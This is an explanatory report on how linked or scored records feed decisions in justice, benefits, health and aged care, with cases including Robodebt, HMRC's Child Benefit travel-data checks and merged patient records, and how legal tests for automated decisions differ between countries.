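| Australia, disability scheme's automation powers | No | Generally not needed | Generally not needed | Needed |

The laws disagree most in the caseworker column because they use different tests. Whether the EU and UK data protection rules apply depends mainly on how much the human contributes, while Canada's directive and Australia's privacy duty depend on how much the machine contributes. Suppose a caseworker checks the wage link carefully, concludes that it is right and cuts Maria's payment because of it. The British rule doesn't apply because the caseworker's involvement is meaningful, but the Australian one does because the link was a key factor in the decision.

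Australia's wider test is workable because agencies have to do so little once it is met. They need only add a paragraph to a privacy policy, whereas under Article 22 the EU office might have to stop using the system. If Australia gave people a right to human reconsideration of every decision in which software was a key factor, agencies would surely argue much harder over the meaning of "substantially".

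The laws also differ on who is responsible. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the organisation that produces a score can be the one making the decision. The Australian duty falls on whoever "arranged for" the program to be used in the decision. In one OAIC example, a company that develops and hosts software for approving customers but doesn't use it itself is treated as merely operating the program. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) adds that organisations relying on somebody else's system may still have to disclose it.

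For a data agency this difference is important. If the ABS's occupation coder classified an applicant's job inside another federal agency's form, and that agency refused a subsidy because of the code, the Australian duty would most likely fall on the agency that refused. Under the European reasoning, the statistics office might have made the decision itself. An office in the EU therefore can't assume that its responsibility ends when it hands over a score about a named person. (Publishing a formula is different, since the office then processes nobody's data to produce a score.)

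None of the tests covers the national table, but the Australian wording comes close. If the poverty estimate that led to the district losing its clinic subsidy came from linked records, the program has used residents' personal information, and the decision affects their access to a service. The wording probably excludes this case through the word "directly", since an estimate for a whole district stands between each person's record and the decision, and through the requirement that the decision significantly affect an individual's rights or interests.

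An office can move from the fourth column to another by adding a person, so the fourth column is less settled than it looks. The office can then say that a caseworker made every decision, even if she accepts false links along with true ones. Her override rate can't show whether her involvement is meaningful in the British or EU sense, for the same reason that a coder's override rate can't show whether the coder's corrections are right. To find out, the office would have to test her on links already known to be false.

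## When linked or scored data reach a court, a clinic or a benefits office

The UK Ministry of Justice uses Splink both to produce statistics and to find the records of people who are about to be sentenced. The software scores record pairs in much the same way for both uses, but a false link that hardly affects a statistical table can harm a person being sentenced.

### One linkage tool, four uses

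The Ministry of Justice lists four uses of Splink. A weekly run links court, prison and probation records for analysts, who don't see names. Splink also finds the probation records of people coming to court to help staff prepare the case for sentencing. A pilot called the Core Person Record links records across courts, prisons and probation as staff create or update them. In another pilot, in Essex, Splink finds the Police National Computer numbers of people on probation. The numbers go to the police each day to check whether any of these people have been arrested.

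Suppose Splink joins the records of two men called David Hughes who share a birth date. One is on probation and the other has never been convicted. The weekly dataset then has one person too few, and no published figure visibly changes.

If the second David is convicted of a minor offence, the court papers prepared for his sentencing might include the first David's record of missed appointments. A probation officer might notice the wrong address, and David or his lawyer could object if they saw the papers. In the Core Person Record, the mistake could spread, because other systems might add new records to the merged identity. In Essex, a probation officer could be told about a stranger's arrest but not about the arrest of the man she supervises.

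In the 2021 census linkage, about 0.04% of links were false, even after extensive clerical review. At that rate, linking each of the ministry's 2.4 million probation records once would produce about 960 false links. The rate for probation records could well be higher, because people in the justice system sometimes use aliases.

According to the ministry, matching is usually automatic, though in some uses staff make the final choice from a list of possible matches. Staff also label samples of record pairs to estimate accuracy. The ministry doesn't treat these labels as ground truth, because a person can't be sure that two records match and people label the same pair differently. It therefore has only a rough idea of how often the links are wrong.

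Splink has no complaint procedure of its own, on the grounds that it "does not directly make decisions about individuals". A judge or magistrate does pass the sentence, but SCHUFA made a similar argument about its credit scores, and as a result a woman couldn't find out why a bank had refused her. The ministry points to the justice system's ordinary complaint procedures, and staff can record a manual override to stop a known error from coming back. That may be enough for a man who sees someone else's history in his file, but it doesn't help if he never learns that software has joined his records to a stranger's. A complaint about a sentence also may not reach the team that can separate the records. The ministry should have a way to contest a link, even though the link isn't itself a decision.

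There are good reasons to use Splink in these places. Staff previously linked operational records using fixed rules and manual work, and the ministry believes Splink makes fewer errors. In November 2025 a member of parliament asked whether Splink could reduce the number of prisoners released by mistake. Jake Richards (2025), in *Prisoners' Release*, replied for the ministry that early testing of the Core Person Record had shown gains in accuracy and timeliness. Better linking could plausibly reduce mistaken releases, because a prisoner might be let out early if his second sentence is on a separate record under a misspelled name and the link is missed.

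### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits, going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, to compare the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their pay in tax records. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the later inquiry, describes the scheme's heavy reliance on "income averaging".

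Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme's software took annual earnings and spread them evenly across the year. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported for a fortnight, the system could generate a debt automatically, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

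Suppose Maria has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims benefits. She then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, or A$26,000 in total, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming, but the software treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in all, even though she owes nothing.

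Both records are accurate and belong to Maria, so a clerical reviewer who checked the link would have been right to approve it. The software drew the wrong inference from that link, so even perfect linkage would have produced the same debt.

A caseworker could have caught it by asking for fortnightly payslips before sending a letter. The department had the power to demand such documents, but Community Legal Centres Australia explains that recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, often with bank statements and payslips from years earlier. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a legal magazine. It was that fast largely because it left the checking to recipients. If checking each case had taken an hour, the department would have needed more than 500 full-time staff.

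Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to cancel every debt that relied even partly on income averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Federal Court approved the A$112 million settlement in June 2021.

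In 2023, the royal commission found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", a verdict Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026).

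Lawyers for the class action over the robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, reopened the settlement in 2024, and the court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, SBS reported, so the average will be about A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, and those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

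### Child benefit and the missing return journeys

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom have to live in the UK to qualify. Some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC sent claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which matched these details to airline passenger records. The Home Office sent back a list of claimants who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) is the main account of what followed.

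The passenger records mostly showed who had planned to fly, so someone who cancelled at the last minute could look like someone who had left. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The matching also used only flights, so families seemed never to have returned if they flew out and came home by ferry, or flew out of Northern Ireland and came back through Dublin and across the land border. In cases like these, the software had matched the right person, and HMRC drew the wrong conclusion from a missing return journey. A few travel records, however, belonged to someone else.

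HMRC knew the data were incomplete. In a 2024 pilot with 200,000 claimants, experienced staff first checked the payroll tax system for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain. This removed 527 of the 4,183 matches they investigated. HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible.

When the full programme began in August 2025, the experienced staff weren't available, so HMRC used temporary staff. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The travel data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the programme had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences from before their child was born.

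HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, then asked for proof of residence. For trips to most European countries, it sent parents an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, and in the busiest week it opened 5,240 enquiries.

HMRC told the auditors that none of this was automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment manually and assessed the evidence before making a final decision. That may well be accurate, but the human review was weak. The staff who suspended the payments had little to go on except the match itself, because they hadn't been asked to check the payroll system, which held the best evidence against it. When HMRC restored a simpler version of the payroll check in late October, it cleared 5,327 people, 22% of the total, within weeks.

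HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave more recent results in a September letter to Parliament. By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants as eligible and found about 9,300 (39%) ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90%) were eligible.

These figures probably contain errors in both directions. HMRC ends payments to people who don't reply to the letter, so some of the 9,300 may be eligible parents. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some of the 14,400 may live abroad.

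HMRC apologised and backdated the payments. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. It estimates that the exercise saved £60 million, so the travel data were useful as a reason to ask questions, though they did not justify stopping payments first.

In March 2026 HMRC restarted the programme using ferry and rail data. It again checks payroll records first, and it gives parents at least a month to reply before suspending payments. A month of Child Benefit for a family with two children is about £195 at current rates. Waiting a month costs HMRC that much for each ineligible family of that size, unless it recovers the money, and spares each eligible one a sudden loss of the same amount.

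By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of them as ineligible. That share will probably rise. In the first round, only 8% of the cases closed by November were ineligible, because people who could prove their eligibility did so early.

### Two patients with one record

The NHS calls it a "confusion" when two patients are linked to the same NHS number. Primary Care Support England's *About Confusions* gives the example of a man who moves to Manchester and registers with a new doctor. The receptionist searches the national register and picks the first person with his name and birth date, who is a different man in Birmingham. Within a week the new patient has a prescription for asthma he doesn't have, and his file contains the other man's medical history.

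In this example a person makes the false link, and the computer systems then use it as if it were correct. Letters, prescriptions and screening invitations can all go to the wrong patient. A national team needs details such as previous addresses to separate the records, and the standard time for a case is ten weeks. The repair doesn't always last. In another example, a practice registered a patient under the wrong number again four hours after the team had separated the two records.

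Australia's Medicare has the same problem, which it calls "intertwined" records. Between 2015 and 2021, staff put another customer's address on one man's record three times, according to Bird & Bird's *ATQ and CEO of Services Australia (Privacy) [2025] AICmr*. The two men had the same name and birth date. The complainant's COVID and flu vaccinations also ended up on another person's record. Information Age's *Man compensated $10,000 over digital doppelganger* reports that his employer required a digital vaccination record in 2021 and that he had to appeal to the chief executive to keep his job. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, blamed human error by its staff and outside providers.

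As a safeguard, the agency put a warning on such accounts and allowed only a specialist team to change them. But the warning didn't prevent further mistakes, and the man had to go through the specialist team even to get a vaccination certificate. Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, awarded him A$10,000 and acknowledged in *Beware the digital doppelganger* that some of the remedies made services harder for him to use.

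The Medical Republic's *Medicare has revealed multiple cases of patients’ claims data being uploaded* describes Medicare claims that were uploaded to the wrong people's My Health Records, the national online health files. A doctor who opened such a file would see no sign that part of the history belonged to someone else.

Leaving records unlinked can also cause harm. In an example from Primary Care Support England's *About Duplicates*, a patient who had moved received a second NHS number because nobody found the first one. Because the two records weren't linked, clinicians could see only part of the patient's history, which led to incorrect prescriptions and delayed referrals.

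A clinic can often avoid this trade-off between missed and wrong matches because staff can ask the patient. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive without an NHS number. A strict rule finds 9,000 of their histories and gets one wrong, while a looser rule finds 9,500 and gets 20 wrong. A researcher would probably choose the looser rule. A hospital could use the strict rule and have staff ask the remaining 1,000 patients for a previous address. At a minute each, this would take about 17 hours in total. The extra work is justified because a wrong history could lead staff to give a patient the wrong medicine.

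### The aged care tool that assessors couldn't override

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool helps decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person. It scores people using what the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls a "rules-based algorithm", and does not link records. An assessor records the person's circumstances, and the tool assigns a funding level. The government began using it for home care in November 2025, after a royal commission recommended a single assessment process.

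An aged care assessor who thought the Integrated Assessment Tool's result was wrong couldn't change it. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, raised this in February 2026. *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (HelloCare, 2026) describes a 91-year-old man who died during a ten-month wait that the tool had treated as acceptable.

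By April 2026, families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The number of complaints doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because some may concern correct results, and other people with wrong results may have been too ill or tired to complain.

The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, defends the tool in HelloCare's *Robo aged care?* (2026). He says that the system is fairer and that waits for an assessment have fallen from up to ten months to consistently under one month. That comparison favours the new system because it starts from the longest of the old waits. The audit office put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, when about 113,150 people were waiting, so a fall to under a month would still be a real improvement.

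Fixed rules also give the same result for the same answers, whoever the assessor is. Letting assessors overrule the tool would lose some of that consistency and might not reduce errors. Like people who review codes, assessors would change some correct results as well as wrong ones, perhaps because they are reluctant to refuse anyone.

That supports testing overrides, and perhaps requiring a written reason and a second assessor. It isn't a good argument for banning them, because a ban also hides information. For example, if assessors keep trying to raise the funding of people with dementia who can still walk and dress themselves, the tool's designers may have given memory too little weight. The designers would learn this much sooner from a list of overrides than from appeals.

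HelloCare reported in April 2026 that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had begun investigating the complaints, but not the algorithm itself. *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman's IAT probe* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports concerns that even the people who review the algorithm's decisions may be unable to override them. If so, an internal review could correct a wrong answer on the form but not a bad rule. In June, the government changed how errors can be corrected, but HelloCare considered the change inadequate.

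### Why a statistic can tolerate errors that a service can't

The child benefit pilot is a good example because HMRC followed up every match. Of the 200,000 claimants in the sample, 1,938 appeared from travel data to have left the country but were eligible or seemed to be working in Britain, so the data raised false alarms for just under 1% of claimants.

A statistician could use these data to estimate how many families were wrongly receiving the benefit from abroad. The pilot confirmed 2,245 ineligible claimants, or 1.1% of the sample. At that rate, about 77,000 of 6.9 million families would be ineligible, with a sampling margin of error of about 3,000. The estimate would leave out anyone the travel data missed, but false alarms wouldn't affect it. In a later year, the statistician could count the matches and multiply by 54%, the share of matches found to be ineligible in the pilot.

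A benefits office has to treat each family as present or absent, and can't suspend part of a payment to reflect uncertainty about a match. Among the families it has matched, the error rate is 46%, not 1%. If it had suspended payments for every match nationwide, about 67,000 families would have lost their money by mistake. The payroll check would have prevented about 18,000 of those suspensions.

The error rate is much higher among matches because most families never leave the country for long, and wrongly flagging even a small share of such a large group can produce as many false alarms as there are real cases. An agency that plans to act on a match should therefore check what share of matches are wrong, which can differ greatly from the share of all records that are wrong.

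Merged patient records are far rarer. The Australian National Audit Office's 2014 audit, *Integrity of Medicare Customer Data*, reports that Medicare staff had recorded 34 intertwined records since 2011–12 in a database of 29.3 million, or about one in 860,000. Staff had surely missed some, but removing the intertwined records would not noticeably change any health statistic. The auditors also found at least 18,000 possible duplicates, or 0.06% of records. They concluded that the number of compromised records was not significant given the size of the database, but that the problem still needed attention because it put privacy and clinical safety at risk. Both judgements are reasonable, since a better average would not have helped the man who nearly lost his job.

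### Different causes need different checks

| Case | Were the right records joined? | What went wrong | Who had to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | They could be | Software assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight | The recipient, with old payslips |
| Child benefit | Usually | HMRC treated a missing return journey as a sign of emigration | The parent, after losing the payment |
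| Merged patient records | No | Staff or providers chose the wrong person | Often the patient |
| Aged care tool | No linkage involved | Assessors couldn't change a result they thought was wrong | The older person, by requesting a review |

Agencies rely on clerical review of record pairs to make linked statistics accurate. More careful review could prevent many merged patient records, but it would not have affected Maria's debt, and it would have caught only the few child benefit cases in which the travel record belonged to someone else.

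Someone needed to test Robodebt's inference before the department sent any letters. Staff could have drawn 200 cases at random and compared the averaged income with real payslips. If even a quarter of the debts had been false, they would have found about 50 in the sample. The test takes a few weeks and requires no knowledge of software.

HMRC did run such a test. Its pilot used experienced staff, a payroll check and one year of travel data. HMRC then changed all three but still relied on the pilot's results. The NAO found that no single senior official was responsible for the programme and that staff had made the key changes without a formal risk assessment. An accuracy figure applies to the whole process, including the people in it, so an agency that replaces its reviewers needs to measure accuracy again.

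Making people prove that the computer is wrong adds to the harm from every other cause. It can also make the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 letters and 400 are mistakes. If 300 of the 400 people send proof and the other 100 are ill, have moved or can't face the form, the agency will record 700 correct decisions instead of 600. A harder form would raise the recorded number further, because fewer people would send proof.
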